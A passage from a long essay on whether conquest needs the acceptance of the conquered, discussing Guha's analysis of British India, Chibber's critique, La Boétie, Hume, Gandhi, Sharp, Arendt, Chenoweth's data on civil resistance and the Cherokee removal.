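Guha puts coercion first because foreigners could not have subjected a whole people on its own land without open force. The Company's early officials spoke frankly of ruling by the sword. Their successors spoke of order, a milder word that covered many kinds of state action. Police agencies in Calcutta wrote some of the city's first medical reports, soldiers ran the campaign against plague in Pune, and military needs shaped the rebuilding of Lucknow after 1857. Workers on the tea plantations of Assam entered contracts of several years before they knew what the work was, and could be arrested for breaking them. During the First World War, officials in the Punjab bribed and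 harassed peasants into giving up their able-bodied men to a supposedly voluntary army. Those who refused risked beatings, torture and sometimes shooting. In Britain, by contrast, habeas corpus protected a person's body from the state.

*Danda* was older and used mostly by Indians. The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu legal text, describe it as a dark, red-eyed god whose power to frighten keeps every creature to its duty. Guha argues that this idea justified coercion that officials did not control. Landlords invoked it to make tenants work without pay, upper castes to beat untouchables, and men to punish women who broke sexual rules. Including this violence adds considerably to the coercion in Guha's scheme. It also makes the total harder to interpret, because landlords might have treated their tenants in much the same way if the British had never come. Such violence shows that India was a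 coercive society, but it doesn't quite show that the British held India by coercion.

The British used the word "improvement" for nearly everything they did to get on with their Indian subjects. Guha includes Western schooling, support for Indian literature, tenancy laws, standard weights and measures, and bans on widow burning and child marriage. The word came into use under Lord Cornwallis, governor-general when the British fixed Bengal's land revenue. He used it or a related word about nineteen times in two official papers of 1789 and 1790. His reasons for improvement were partly military. He wrote that a landholder with a secure and profitable estate would have no motive to want a change of rulers if a foreign power invaded. William Bentinck, who governed from 1828 to 1835, worried that most of the influential classes disliked the British and would not help them in an emergency. He energetically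 promoted English education and social reform, partly to win these classes over.

Indians of high standing appealed to dharma for a similar purpose. Dharma gave superiors a duty to protect and support those below them, which made it useful for keeping the peace between classes. In December 1929, when peasants in the United Provinces were rising against their landlords, Gandhi urged landlords to think of themselves as trustees for their tenants. His model landlord would set up schools and clean the village's well. Two weeks later Gandhi's newspaper printed a speech in which the industrialist G. D. Birla told a conference of merchants that capitalists ought to serve society, and warned that communism would grow if they neglected this duty.

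The British idiom of collaboration was obedience, which Guha traces to David Hume and Jeremy Bentham. They taught that subjects should normally obey because government serves their happiness. Guha's example is again Gandhi, who at the start of the Boer War in 1899 offered the British army the services of Indians in South Africa, unpaid and without conditions. Over a thousand of them went on to serve as stretcher-bearers, though the authorities insisted on paying them 20 shillings a week, 15 less than white bearers got. Gandhi said he wanted to prove that Indians were worthy subjects of the queen, but he also said they had volunteered because they were British subjects and demanded their rights as such. Guha sees this as a significant slip, because a colonial subject had duties but no rights, and Gandhi had begun to talk like a citizen while trying to prove his loyalty.

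*Bhakti*, the Indian counterpart, is devotion whose chief mood is a servant's towards a master. Guha calls it an ideology of subordination because it let peasants, artisans and wives think of their unpaid service as freely given, although the arrangement was backed by force. In the nineteenth century, the Bengali novelist Bankimchandra tried to modernise bhakti with ideas from the French philosopher Auguste Comte. He argued that a virtuous man of low caste deserved devotion too, but also told his readers to revere the king as the father of society.

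Resistance took a British form when Indians held meetings, marched, petitioned and struck. It drew on the principle, from Locke and the revolution of 1688, that subjects may resist a government that breaks its contract with them. The British taught this principle in their Indian schools but didn't apply it, so educated Indians complained for several generations that British rule was un-British. Dharmic protest was based on duty rather than rights. A ruler has a duty to protect his subjects, and if he fails, they have a duty to set things right. One passage of the *Mahabharata*, the Sanskrit epic, tells subjects to kill a king who promises protection and doesn't give it, as they would a mad dog. Guha counts peasant risings as dharmic protest, along with mass desertions by labourers and sit-down protests in front of the wrongdoer. Officials found such protests very hard to predict, and Gandhi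 was frightened when they turned violent.

Dharmic protest has something in common with Hobbes's exchange of obedience for protection. But for Hobbes, a subject whose ruler no longer protects him is merely free to submit to someone else, whereas in the *Mahabharata* he may be obliged to fight. People who believe this might obey a conqueror for a century, and in some sense accept him, without ever giving him an unconditional promise.

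### Carrying loads in Kumaun

Kumaun, a hill region in the Himalayas, shows how the elements fit together. Ranajit Guha takes the facts from a 1985 essay by the historian Ramachandra Guha. The government required landholders there to supply labour and services to officials on tour and to Europeans who came for sport. It also demanded men for public works. Officially it paid for all this, but in practice villagers got nothing for carrying civil and army baggage, putting up rest huts, preparing ground for buildings and roads, and hauling iron and timber for bridges.

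The chiefs who ruled the hills before the British had demanded some of this labour as a customary due. The British kept the custom and gave it something close to the force of law, and the forest department routinely organised the labour. Guha sees this as a typical paradox of colonial rule, because the most advanced capitalist country in the world was strengthening a feudal practice. He uses the case to illustrate coercion, which here combined the chiefs' customary claim with the regulations of a British office.

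The promise of wages would have counted as persuasion if anyone had kept it. Appeals to custom may also have persuaded people a little, by making a foreign official's demand look like an old one. A porter who carried a touring magistrate's tent collaborated, as did the landholder who found him for the job. If the porter went only because he feared what would happen otherwise, he acquiesced without consenting. A neighbour who hid in the forest to avoid the work resisted. Resistance grew as people became more determined to refuse, and officials responded by increasingly treating forced labour as a question of order.

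Kumaun is an easy case because British rule there involved so little persuasion. A law student in Calcutta who read Locke in English and hoped for a judgeship lived under the same government but experienced it very differently. The scheme describes both the student and the porter well enough, but it gives no rule for weighing many porters against one student, or for deciding whether the student should count for more because the government needed men like him to run its courts.

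### A state that came from outside

Guha's main reason for thinking that coercion prevailed overall is that the colonial state did not develop out of Indian society. In his account, a European state grew out of its own society and later raised itself above it, whereas the colonial state was above Indian society from the beginning. It had no institutions in which the rulers and the ruled could bargain, and it could not acquire them without ceasing to be colonial. He thinks this is why Britain, which had supposedly built a hegemonic culture at home, had to coexist in India with a culture it could neither absorb nor abolish. In his words, the colonial state could not "assimilate the civil society of the colonized to itself".

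He supports this by arguing at length against the idea that the British brought India the rule of law. Henry Dodwell, a British historian of the empire, wrote in 1925 that law had replaced force as the basis of the state after the Mutiny of 1857, although in the same book he called his countrymen in India despots. Guha responds that for the first hundred of about 190 years of British rule, this law consisted of executive orders and regulations. Appointed officials dominated the legislatures for the next three-quarters of a century. Some 3 per cent of adults could vote under the Government of India Act of 1919, and 14 per cent under the Act of 1935, on an estimate that Guha considers inflated. Even then, the viceroy and his executive still made the important decisions. Until the end of the nineteenth century, the courts applied one standard to whites and another to Indians.

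Guha cites two moderates, Rabindranath Tagore and Gandhi, who had both started out believing in British ideals. Tagore, the Bengali poet, wrote between 1893 and 1903 that an Englishman could easily hit an Indian, since he was hitting a mere individual, but if the Indian hit back, the judge would see an attack on the authority of the state. Gandhi gave the British the benefit of the doubt for some twenty years, then told the court at his trial in 1922 that British rule rested on organised force and an effective system of terror. Guha suggests that if persuasion had failed with these men, it was unlikely to have succeeded in general.

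This is good evidence that Indians had very little say in their government, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between coercion and persuasion, because people have often accepted governments they had no vote in. Earlier in the same essay, Guha also concedes a point that fits poorly with his conclusion. He writes that one can hardly exaggerate the success of improvement as a strategy. Together with a good deal of force, it helped the British contain popular hostility despite the great revolts of 1857 and 1942 and many local ones, largely because the Indian elite acted as go-betweens. Some thirty pages later, he says that the improvers were not persuasive enough to end the regime's sense of isolation.

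The two statements are compatible if the British persuaded the elite, and the elite then helped to keep everyone else quiet, which seems a plausible picture of British India. But then whether British rule lacked hegemony depends on how much weight to give a small group who were partly persuaded and extremely useful to the British, and Guha's definition leaves that open.

### Spurious hegemony

Guha thinks many historians missed how clearly coercion prevailed in British India because they took it for granted that capitalism had done there what they believed it had done in Europe. They therefore credited British rule with a spurious hegemony. Histories sympathetic to the empire portrayed British rule as resting on the consent of its subjects. Nationalist histories did the same for the leaders of the independence movement, presenting them as expressing the will of the whole people.

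Guha traced the mistake to a confusion between what capital tends to do and what it achieves. Karl Marx had argued that capital tends to spread everywhere and break down every older way of life, but keeps running into limits it creates itself. Marx used this gap between tendency and result to judge revolutions. The French did away with feudal dues in a single day in 1789, he noted, three weeks after the fall of the Bastille. In Prussia in 1848, the dues survived four months after the barricades went up, because the middle-class leaders preferred to compromise with the old order and abandoned the peasants. Guha wanted historians of India to apply the same standard. He thought liberal historians couldn't, because they already assumed that capital had succeeded.

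Guha has a point that a conquering government produces most of the records of its own rule, so historians who rely on them will think the country was calmer than it was. Records that show little unrest are therefore poor evidence of whether people consented. If historians had a motive to invent hegemony, we have reason to distrust their claims, but we still need independent grounds for saying that the government lacked hegemony.

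Guha also made the same charge against the Indian nationalist elite. The sociologist Vivek Chibber, the argument's chief critic, quotes the most important passages in *Subaltern Studies Revisited* (Chibber 2014). In them, Guha blames the Indian bourgeoisie for its "failure to measure up to the heroism of the European bourgeoisie". Industry under British rule was too stunted for Indian capitalists to offer workers much, so they tried to settle their conflict with workers "by discipline rather than by persuasion". The Indian National Congress, the main nationalist party, therefore never spoke for most peasants and workers, who had politics of their own.

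This extension makes it harder to use hegemony as a test of conquest. The leaders of Congress were not foreigners and had conquered nobody. If they too had dominance without hegemony, rulers can lack hegemony for reasons unrelated to an unfinished conquest, such as a weak economy or a divided society. The party also took over the government in 1947, won elections and held power for decades.

### Did Europe have it either?

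Guha's argument relies heavily on a contrast with Europe that Chibber argues is false in his 2013 book, *Postcolonial Theory and the Specter of Capital*. Guha believed that in the English revolution of the 1640s and the French revolution of 1789, a vigorous bourgeoisie overthrew feudalism and brought the common people into a single political order with itself. In his summary of the book, Chibber says that neither revolution achieved this. According to him, the European bourgeoisie was no more committed to this goal than the Indian one, and political life was no more integrated after the European revolutions than it was in India in 1948.

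Partha Chatterjee, a political theorist and leading member of the Subaltern Studies group, answered Chibber in a public debate in New York in April 2013. According to Chibber, Chatterjee said that Guha had made no claims about the classic European revolutions and had only criticised historians of colonial India for the comparisons they drew. Chatterjee also said that Guha used "bourgeoisie" to mean the middle-class leaders of Congress, not capitalists, and that if Guha had any European country in mind, it was mid-twentieth-century Britain. Chattopadhyaya, a historian who responded to a later talk by Chibber, also held that Guha's critique did not depend on whether his version of European history was accurate.

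Chibber answered mostly by quoting Guha's book. Guha wrote that the bourgeoisie had spoken for all of society in "its historic triumphs in England in 1648 and France in 1789". He placed Birla, one of the richest industrialists in India, in the most advanced section of the Indian bourgeoisie. He also described the working class as that bourgeoisie's opposite, which would make little sense if he meant lawyers and civil servants. Chibber found no mention in the book of Britain in 1945, but Guha did refer to the liberal culture of nineteenth-century Britain.

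Chibber seems to be right about what Guha wrote. Guha asks outright why the universal ambitions of British capital produced a hegemonic culture in Britain but not in India, a question that makes sense only if he believed they had produced one in Britain.

Whether Chibber is right about Europe is a larger question, but support for his view is easy to find. The English revolution ended with the king's son on the throne in 1660. Even after the Reform Act of 1832, only about one man in five in England and Wales could vote, and no women could. That was a smaller share of adults than could vote in India under the Act of 1935, although British voters, unlike Indian voters, chose a parliament that could bring down a government. Guha treats the narrow Indian franchise as a mark of autocracy, so he would have to say something similar about Britain in the years when it was supposedly hegemonic.

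Some of Guha's defenders concede part of this. Kafila's *Partha Chatterjee on Subaltern Studies, Marxism and Vivek Chibber* declared Chatterjee the clear winner of the debate. In the discussion under the post, the political theorist Aditya Nigam pointed out that Gramsci had already described a European bourgeoisie that lacked hegemony, in his notes on Italy's passive revolution. Nigam thought Guha's phrasing closely echoed those notes, and he saw no need today to keep everything Guha had taken from Marx or Gramsci. Another contributor credited Chibber with showing that the Western bourgeoisie was timid too. He summarised Chibber's book as arguing that ordinary people in the West closed the gap between elite and popular politics themselves, through struggles lasting hundreds of years.

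Chatterjee's version of the comparison may be better than Guha's. Britain gave all adults the vote on equal terms in 1928, while in the 1930s a viceroy appointed in London still governed India, with a small electorate beneath him. This contrast does not depend on a heroic bourgeoisie in 1648. Chibber does not deny that colonial rule was despotic, but he disputes Guha's explanation of the despotism as something capital did in the colonies after giving up a mission it had pursued at home. Guha's description of India can be right even if that explanation is wrong. Scholars still defend other parts of the work, and Mookerjea (2024), in *Hegemony without hegemony*, upholds Guha's thesis that the common people had a political life independent of the elite.

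However, this description doesn't give us a way to test whether a conquest is complete. Suppose Chibber is right that the governments of England in 1700 and France in 1800 had no hegemony over most of their people. Hardly anyone thinks the conquest of England was still incomplete in 1700. If settled states commonly lack hegemony, then its absence from India in 1850 doesn't show that the British conquest was incomplete. One could reply that those European states were also incomplete until their people won a share in them. But then whether a state is "complete" would have no connection with whether it can collect its taxes and survive a revolt, which was the reason for asking.

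Suppose instead that Chatterjee's comparison is the right one, and that Britain in 1945 had the hegemony that British India lacked. The lack of hegemony would then distinguish a colony from a democracy. But it wouldn't show that a conquest is incomplete without hegemony, because Britain's rulers had governed securely for generations before they had it. Hegemony would look more like something a government may acquire long after its hold on the country is complete.

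Guha never offered hegemony as a general test of conquest, and one of his remarks suggests it would be a poor one. Before the rise of the bourgeoisie, he writes, conquerors, kings and barons were content to rule subject populations without trying to absorb them into a common culture. Dominance in such societies neither needed nor obtained hegemony. If hegemony were the test, almost every conquest before modern times would fail it, including many that lasted for centuries. Guha criticized the British for ruling India like these older conquerors while claiming to do something better.

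Guha's scheme does contain a different stopping point. A relation of dominance and subordination ends, he says, when resistance grows until it has eliminated collaboration, so that porters will no longer carry, clerks copy or peasants pay. By his own account, Indian politics never reached that point under British rule.

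## The view that every ruler depends on the obedience of the ruled

Other writers have built a theory of government on the point where Guha stops, when the ruled no longer collaborate. They argue that nobody can hold a country by force alone, because a ruler's force consists of people who have to obey him before he can frighten anyone else. Hobbes and Gramsci both allowed that a victorious conqueror might still lack the acceptance he needed. On this third view, he can't lack it for long, because without it he would have no soldiers or tax collectors to keep him in place. Pure dominance is therefore impossible, and every lasting conquest already involves some kind of acceptance.

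### One man and a million subjects

Étienne de La Boétie wrote *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* in about 1552, as a law student at Orléans. It circulated in manuscript and reached print only after his death in 1563. He wanted to know why a million people would serve one man, often a cowardly one, who had no power except what they gave him. In *Anti-Dictator*, an English translation of the essay, he points out that the tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that his subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He tells them, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." They needn't attack the tyrant, since he will fall like a statue without its pedestal once they stop supporting him.

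Refusing to obey must be dangerous for those who do it first, although La Boétie says that it requires no sacrifice and that he wouldn't urge it if it did. A million people who refuse together may be safe, but the first hundred will probably be hanged. He partly recognises this problem. He writes that the people who still loved freedom under the Ottoman sultan achieved nothing, however many they were, because they did not know one another. So a ruler may depend on his subjects taken together without depending on any one of them, and as long as they can't coordinate, he can deal with them one at a time.

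He also makes an exception for conquest. When defeat in war forces a nation to serve, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants after losing to Sparta, he thinks we should grieve but not be surprised. He asks instead why people go on serving later. His answer is that the first generation submits under constraint, and the next obeys without regret because it has known nothing else. He tells how the people of Sardis, in Lydia, rebelled after Cyrus of Persia captured their city. Cyrus did not want to sack so fine a city or pay for an army to police it, so he opened brothels, taverns and public games there, and never again had to use force against the Lydians. The story may be a legend, but it illustrates La Boétie's view that a conqueror wins a country by force and can then hold it through habit and amusement instead of a garrison.

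Later in the essay, La Boétie gives a different explanation of how tyrants last. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder. They have six hundred under them who profit in turn, and the six hundred promote six thousand to govern provinces and handle money. By the end of the chain, hundreds of thousands, perhaps millions, have some stake in the tyranny. La Boétie writes that the tyrant uses some of his subjects to subdue others, as a man splits a log with a wedge of the same wood.

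This is more believable than a million people serving one man for no reason, but it weakens the remedy. The tyrant will fall if the six hundred desert him, but if only the peasants refuse to serve, they will have to face the six thousand, who are armed and have a good deal to lose.

### Hume's guards

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the argument its best-known form in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume writes that force is always on the side of the governed because they far outnumber their governors. He concludes that governors have only opinion to support them, in the most military despotism as well as in the freest state.

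Hume used "opinion" to mean roughly what writers on this subject call consent. People may think that they benefit from having a government and that this one is about as good as any other they could easily get. They may also think that the ruler has a right to rule, usually because his family or office is long established, or that property rights deserve respect. Hume knew that people also obey from fear or in hope of a reward, but he thought these motives were secondary. A ruler can physically overpower only a few people himself, so to frighten a province he needs others to do the punishing. If he controls them by fear too, he needs still others to punish them. Eventually he must rely on people who serve him for some other reason.

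This argument has a gap, because the chain of fear might run in a circle instead of ending. Each guard may obey because he expects the other guards to punish him if he doesn't, while they privately expect the same. Hume leaves room for this when he says that a tyrant's further power rests on our own opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". A ruler could then survive for a while because people mistakenly believe that somebody supports him.

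Even if Hume's regress argument works, it shows that a ruler needs willing obedience from the soldiers, police and officials who act for him, but it doesn't show that he needs it from the population at large. Hume's own examples are an Egyptian sultan and a Roman emperor. Either could herd ordinary people about "like brute beasts" and ignore what they wanted. But the sultan needed the good opinion of his mamluks (soldiers whom Egypt's rulers bought abroad as slaves), and the emperor needed that of his praetorian guard.

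People often confuse the claim that a ruler depends on the obedience of his agents with the stronger claim that he depends on the obedience of the governed as a whole. The difference matters a great deal for conquest, because an invader brings his first agents with him. If they are loyal and strong enough, all the conquered could hate him without threatening his hold, unless he needs something else from them. Hume's remark that force is on the side of the governed would support the stronger claim, but only if the governed can act together and their numbers outweigh the guards' weapons and training. Those conditions hold in some times and places, but Hume presents his remark as if it were always true.

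A ruler may also depend on the population because he wants its crops, taxes or labour. He then needs people to work, but he does not need them to approve of him. How much he needs from them depends on why he took control.

### Gandhi's shopkeepers

Mohandas Gandhi applied the stronger claim to India in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), a dialogue between an impatient Reader and an Editor who speaks for Gandhi. According to Rothermund, in *Gandhi's Hind Swaraj as a Political Manifesto*, the book grew out of Gandhi's talks in London with his friend Pranjeevan Mehta, when some young Indians were turning to terrorism. The book contained the reasons for Gandhi's later campaign of non-cooperation.

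The Editor says that Indians gave India to the English rather than having it taken from them. Indians bought the Company's goods, helped its officers and were tempted by its silver. Warring Indian princes asked for the Company's help and used its army. The same causes keep the English in India, so "the sword is entirely useless for holding India". Indians keep the English there out of what Gandhi calls base self-interest, because Indians like English commerce, and strengthen the English hold by quarrelling among themselves.

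Gandhi's claim that the sword was useless for holding India doesn't quite fit his other remarks in *Hind Swaraj*. He says that the English could not have such a hold on India without the railways, and that Indians had kept silent until now because they were cowed, presumably by fear of something. The English may have relied heavily on Indians who had their own reasons for helping them use force, but that doesn't make force useless.

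Gandhi is more careful in his closing address to the English, where he says there is no need to debate whether they hold India by the sword or by his consent. He concedes that India could not beat them in a fight, but says that if they refuse his terms, Indians will "cease to play the ruled". The English may then blow them to pieces with cannon, but they cannot move one step without Indian help.

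A ruler may be able to kill everyone in a province and still be unable to profit from it. Gandhi had just argued that the English were in India for trade, and dead or idle Indians would neither buy cloth nor grow cotton. His threat of non-cooperation was therefore well suited to the English, but it would have meant little to a conqueror who wanted only the land.

### Sharp's sources of power

Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, spent decades turning this idea into a technique. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argued that no ruler's power is intrinsic to him. It comes from six sources in the society he governs:

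- authority, the subjects' belief that he has a right to command;
- human resources, the people who obey and assist him, with their organisations;
- the skills and knowledge of those people;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared faith;
- material resources, including property, money, communications and transport;
- sanctions, the punishments he can use.

Sharp had given the same list in a 1973 book. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay by Brian Martin, notes that Sharp was opposing the idea of power as a single block belonging to whoever is at the top. In Sharp's account, a ruler can lose power in stages. When people stop believing in his right to rule, some of them withhold cooperation. He punishes them, but to do so he needs police and soldiers, who may grow lax or mutiny. Punishment also works only if people fear it enough to resume obeying. If enough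 groups and institutions hold out for long enough, the ruler is left with no more power than an ordinary person.

Sharp acknowledged that part of the population often remains loyal, and that rulers can use loyal police and soldiers against the rest. If the subjects have no organisations of their own, the ruler can deal with them one by one. So he attached great importance to churches, unions, villages and other bodies that can act independently of the state. Gramsci grouped much the same bodies under civil society. Sharp also wrote that disobedience thwarts rulers in proportion to how many people disobey, how many institutions refuse to cooperate, and how far the rulers depend on them.

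The last of these makes dependence a matter of degree. Sharp usually wrote as though rulers everywhere depended heavily on the ruled, but a foreign conqueror can bring several of the six sources from home, including soldiers, engineers and money. Only the belief in his authority and the habit of obeying him have to come from the conquered, and he may be willing to do without those if he can pay for more guards. Applying Sharp's list to British India therefore means finding out which of the six sources the British brought with them and which they found there.

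### Arendt on power and violence

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt distinguished force from support more sharply than anyone else in this group. *On Violence* (Arendt, 1970) defines power as the human ability to act in concert. Power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group stays together, and its extreme form is all against one. Violence relies on implements, so up to a point it doesn't need many people, and in its extreme form one person uses it against everyone else.

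Hannah Arendt thought the history of revolutions showed that violence alone cannot sustain a government. Governments have always been far better armed than their people, so hardly any revolutions would have succeeded if weapons decided the outcome. But this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. During the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons passed to the rebels within hours. Even a totalitarian ruler who rules mainly by torture needs secret police and informers, and Arendt concluded that no government based exclusively on the means of violence has ever existed.

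Arendt's example of slavery shows that this is again an argument about agents. She says that slaves always outnumbered their masters and that the masters' organised solidarity kept them down. The masters needed one another's support, but for centuries they got the slaves' labour without the slaves' support.

Foreign invasion is different in her view, because violence and power can then meet in nearly pure form. An invader can easily dominate a conquered nation that has a feeble government and is unused to political life. Otherwise he will have great difficulty, and will immediately try to set up a government of local collaborators as a native base of support. Her example was Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Soviet tanks met entirely nonviolent resistance. Domination in such a case is difficult but not impossible, she wrote. Violence can always destroy power, and a gun produces the most instant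 and perfect obedience, but it can never produce power.

Arendt thought Gandhi's lesson applied less widely than he believed. Against Stalin's Russia, Hitler's Germany or pre-war Japan, she thought, the outcome would have been "massacre and submission". But she allowed for exceptions. Bernstein recalls in *Violence* that her book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann held up Denmark, which resisted the deportation of its Jews, as a model of effective nonviolent protest. She reported that German officials stationed in Denmark had lost their hardness after meeting open resistance. If so, Danish resistance worked largely by making the occupier's own agents less reliable, which fits the claim that rulers depend on their agents better than the claim that they depend on the whole population.

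### Counting campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested a version of the theory with data on campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that had at least 1,000 participants and tried to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or secede. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it achieved its full aim soon after its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. According to the encyclopedia article *Erica Chenoweth*, 53 per cent of more than 100 nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of more than 200 violent ones.

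The advantage of nonviolent campaigns varied with their aim. Against foreign occupiers, the case closest to conquest, they did only slightly better than armed ones. None of the nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 armed ones did.

These results count against the view that the better-armed side must win, but they are weaker evidence on whether every ruler depends on the obedience of the ruled. Nearly half the governments that faced a large nonviolent campaign survived it. People also choose their methods with some idea of the odds, and may march where they expect the police to hesitate and take up arms where they don't, so part of the difference in success rates could come from differences between the governments rather than between the methods.

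Chenoweth and Stephan found that campaigns were much more likely to succeed when members of the security forces changed sides. Peace Magazine attributes the advantage of nonviolence partly to the reluctance of police and soldiers to shoot unarmed people. Large crowds matter too, but they can be a small share of the population. In the original data, every campaign in which at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part succeeded. If a government falls when 96 per cent of people have stayed at home, the crowd has probably won by convincing officials and soldiers that the regime isn't worth defending, rather than by depriving it of taxpayers.

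Chenoweth later found exceptions to the 3.5 per cent rule. One was Bahrain, where the monarchy survived mass protests in 2011. It had recruited many of its police abroad, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent forces to support it. This reliance on foreign forces fits La Boétie's observation that bad kings hire foreigners because they dare not arm the people they have wronged.

The success rates have since fallen. For *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, Chenoweth and Christopher Shay revised the data for 1945 to 2013, recording each campaign's size, the repression it faced and the behaviour of the regime's elites year by year. They found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns had been declining since 2001. According to Sojourners' *Why Today’s Protests Are Easier to Start…and Less Successful*, Chenoweth puts the rate at about 70 per cent in the 1990s and about 30 per cent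 from 2010 to 2017. A later count in Peace Magazine puts success since 2010 at under 34 per cent for nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent for violent ones. Chenoweth's research group at Harvard, the Nonviolent Action Lab, reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010.

Greater brutality does not seem to explain this. Waging Nonviolence (2017) reports Chenoweth's finding that 23 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and 68 per cent of violent ones faced mass killings between 1955 and 2013, and that such killings had become rarer in nonviolent campaigns. But participation has shrunk. Chenoweth (2020), in the *Journal of Democracy*, mentioned cleverer government responses but put more weight on the movements' neglect of coalitions, local organising and planning.

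This can be read as support for Sharp, since fewer governments may have fallen because fewer people withdrew their cooperation. But a defender of his theory can explain any failed campaign by saying that too few people took part, or the wrong people. A proper test would measure, before protests start, how much each government depends on its people, and then check whether the less dependent governments survive more often. Bahrain suggests that they might, but it is only one case.

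### Rule that wants the land

Gandhi's threat assumed a conqueror who would lose something if the conquered stopped work. The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe argued in his 2006 essay *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* that settler colonies were different, because settlers came to stay and their aim was territory. They didn't found their colonies mainly to profit from native labour, so the natives were in the way simply by living there. Wolfe called the result a logic of elimination. It could mean killing, expulsion, breaking up common land into private plots, taking children away, or absorbing people until nobody counted as native.

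He compared how white Americans treated enslaved black people, whose obedience they needed every day, with how they treated Indians, whom they wanted to disappear. Slaveholders grew richer as the number of enslaved people rose, so the law made slavery hereditary, and later racial rules counted anyone with any African ancestry as black. More Indians meant more claims on land, so officials tended to count people of mixed descent as less and less Indian.

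The removal of the Cherokees from the American south-east shows how this worked. By the 1820s many of them were farmers, and some owned slaves. They had a written constitution, a newspaper and a script for their own language. Cherokee warriors had fought beside Andrew Jackson against the Creeks in 1814. The Cherokees had offered the United States a good deal of the acceptance a conqueror might want. Wolfe thought this made things worse for them, because settled farms were a sign that they meant to remain.

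Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, when Jackson was president. In March 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but Georgia began giving out Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery that autumn. An 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokees in the east. That December, a small group with no authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land there for 5 million dollars. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, with one vote to spare.

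In May 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with about 7,000 soldiers and militia, who took Cherokee families from their homes and held them in camps. By the usual estimate, some 4,000 people died in the camps or on the way to what is now Oklahoma, though historians dispute the number. About 1,000 Cherokee stayed in the mountains of North Carolina.

Scott had nearly one armed man for every two Cherokees. No government could afford to maintain that ratio of troops to people permanently, which is one reason conquerors seek submission. But Scott needed the men only for a season. A conqueror who can do without a population may find it cheaper to expel them once than to pay every year to hold them down, even if they accept nothing.

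The army did use Cherokee cooperation. After the first parties it sent west had suffered badly from heat and sickness, Scott agreed that Ross and the Cherokee council should organise the rest of the removal. Their help saved trouble and probably lives. But withholding it would hardly have saved their country, since most Cherokees were already in the camps.

Acceptance gives odd results as a test of whether the conquest of Cherokee Georgia was complete. If the people who lived there in 1830 had to accept Georgia's rule, the conquest was never complete, although Georgia has governed the land without serious challenge from them ever since. If whoever lives there now has to accept it, the conquest was complete as soon as Georgia had replaced the Cherokees with its own citizens, which makes expulsion a quick way to win consent. Hobbes's distinction between overcoming and conquering works better.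 In his terms, Georgia acquired the land but did not conquer its people, whom the United States still had to deal with as subjects further west.

One could object that few settler states managed without any native obedience. Early colonists often needed native food, guides and allies, and cattle stations in northern Australia depended on Aboriginal labour well into the twentieth century. Wolfe knew this, and his claim was about what the settlers ultimately wanted. He also denied that such conquests finish on a particular date, writing that "invasion is a structure not an event", and he counted later efforts to turn Indians into ordinary citizens as part of the same invasion. Those efforts did ask for a rather deep kind of acceptance, but by then the settlers already had most of the land.

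The Cherokee removal contradicts the claim that every conqueror depends on the people he conquers, but not the claim that rulers depend on their agents. A settler state depends heavily on its settlers, and Georgia needed the winners of its land lottery. Scott needed soldiers who would obey orders that some of them disliked.

### Arendt's robot soldiers

Arendt names a case in which even the claim about agents might fail. Straight after saying that no government has ever rested on violence alone, she writes that only the development of robot soldiers could change "this fundamental ascendancy of power over violence". Such soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might conceivably permit "one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". The idea was not hers, since earlier in the book she quotes the engineer M. W. Thring's prediction that robots would make human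 soldiers obsolete within a very few years, which also appears in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the essay version of her argument. Berkowitz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination*, connects the passage with artificial intelligence and drones.

She argues that violence depends on power because a ruler needs helpers, and she concedes that a machine could remove that need by replacing them. She does not say that the man with the button would have power in her sense, and she can't, because she defines power as people acting together. She says only that he could *destroy* anyone he pleased, which is less than governing them. She also does not consider who would build and repair the robots.

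But the concession goes further than that verb suggests, because a few pages later she says that a gun produces instant and perfect obedience. If so, the man with the button could do more than empty a province. He could order its people to bring in the harvest, and they would probably obey. He would still need their labour, but he would not need anyone's support to get it.

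## What British rule in India rested on, and why it ended

The British governed India through people, most of them Indians who could in principle have stopped work, so India is a fair test of the rival views of acceptance. If Hobbes was right, British rule should have been secure once its rivals had submitted and people were living openly under its protection. If a conquest also needs hegemony, rule without it should have had great trouble surviving a serious crisis. And if every ruler depends on the obedience of the ruled, as Gandhi and Sharp held, British rule should have fallen when enough Indians refused to cooperate.

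### Officials, soldiers and princes

After 1858 the most senior officials belonged to the Indian Civil Service (ICS), which recruited by competitive examination. According to *Britain in India, 1858–1947*, it had about 900 members in the early years of Crown rule. Most of them were posted to one of British India's 235 districts, where they collected the land revenue, tried criminal cases and dealt with almost anything else that came up. Below them were 13,000 other civil servants, about half of them European or Eurasian, and below those were ten times as many Indians in the worst-paid jobs. Ewing says in *Administering India* that the ICS never had more than 1,200 members and remained overwhelmingly British until the twentieth century.

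The Census of India counted 294 million people in March 1901, roughly 62 million of them in the princely states. More than 500 of these states existed, some as large as a European kingdom and others no bigger than an estate. Their rulers kept their own courts, police and taxes, but left foreign policy to the British and were expected to listen to a British adviser. In the provinces that the British governed directly, even 1,200 Indian Civil Service men would have meant only one for about every 190,000 people.

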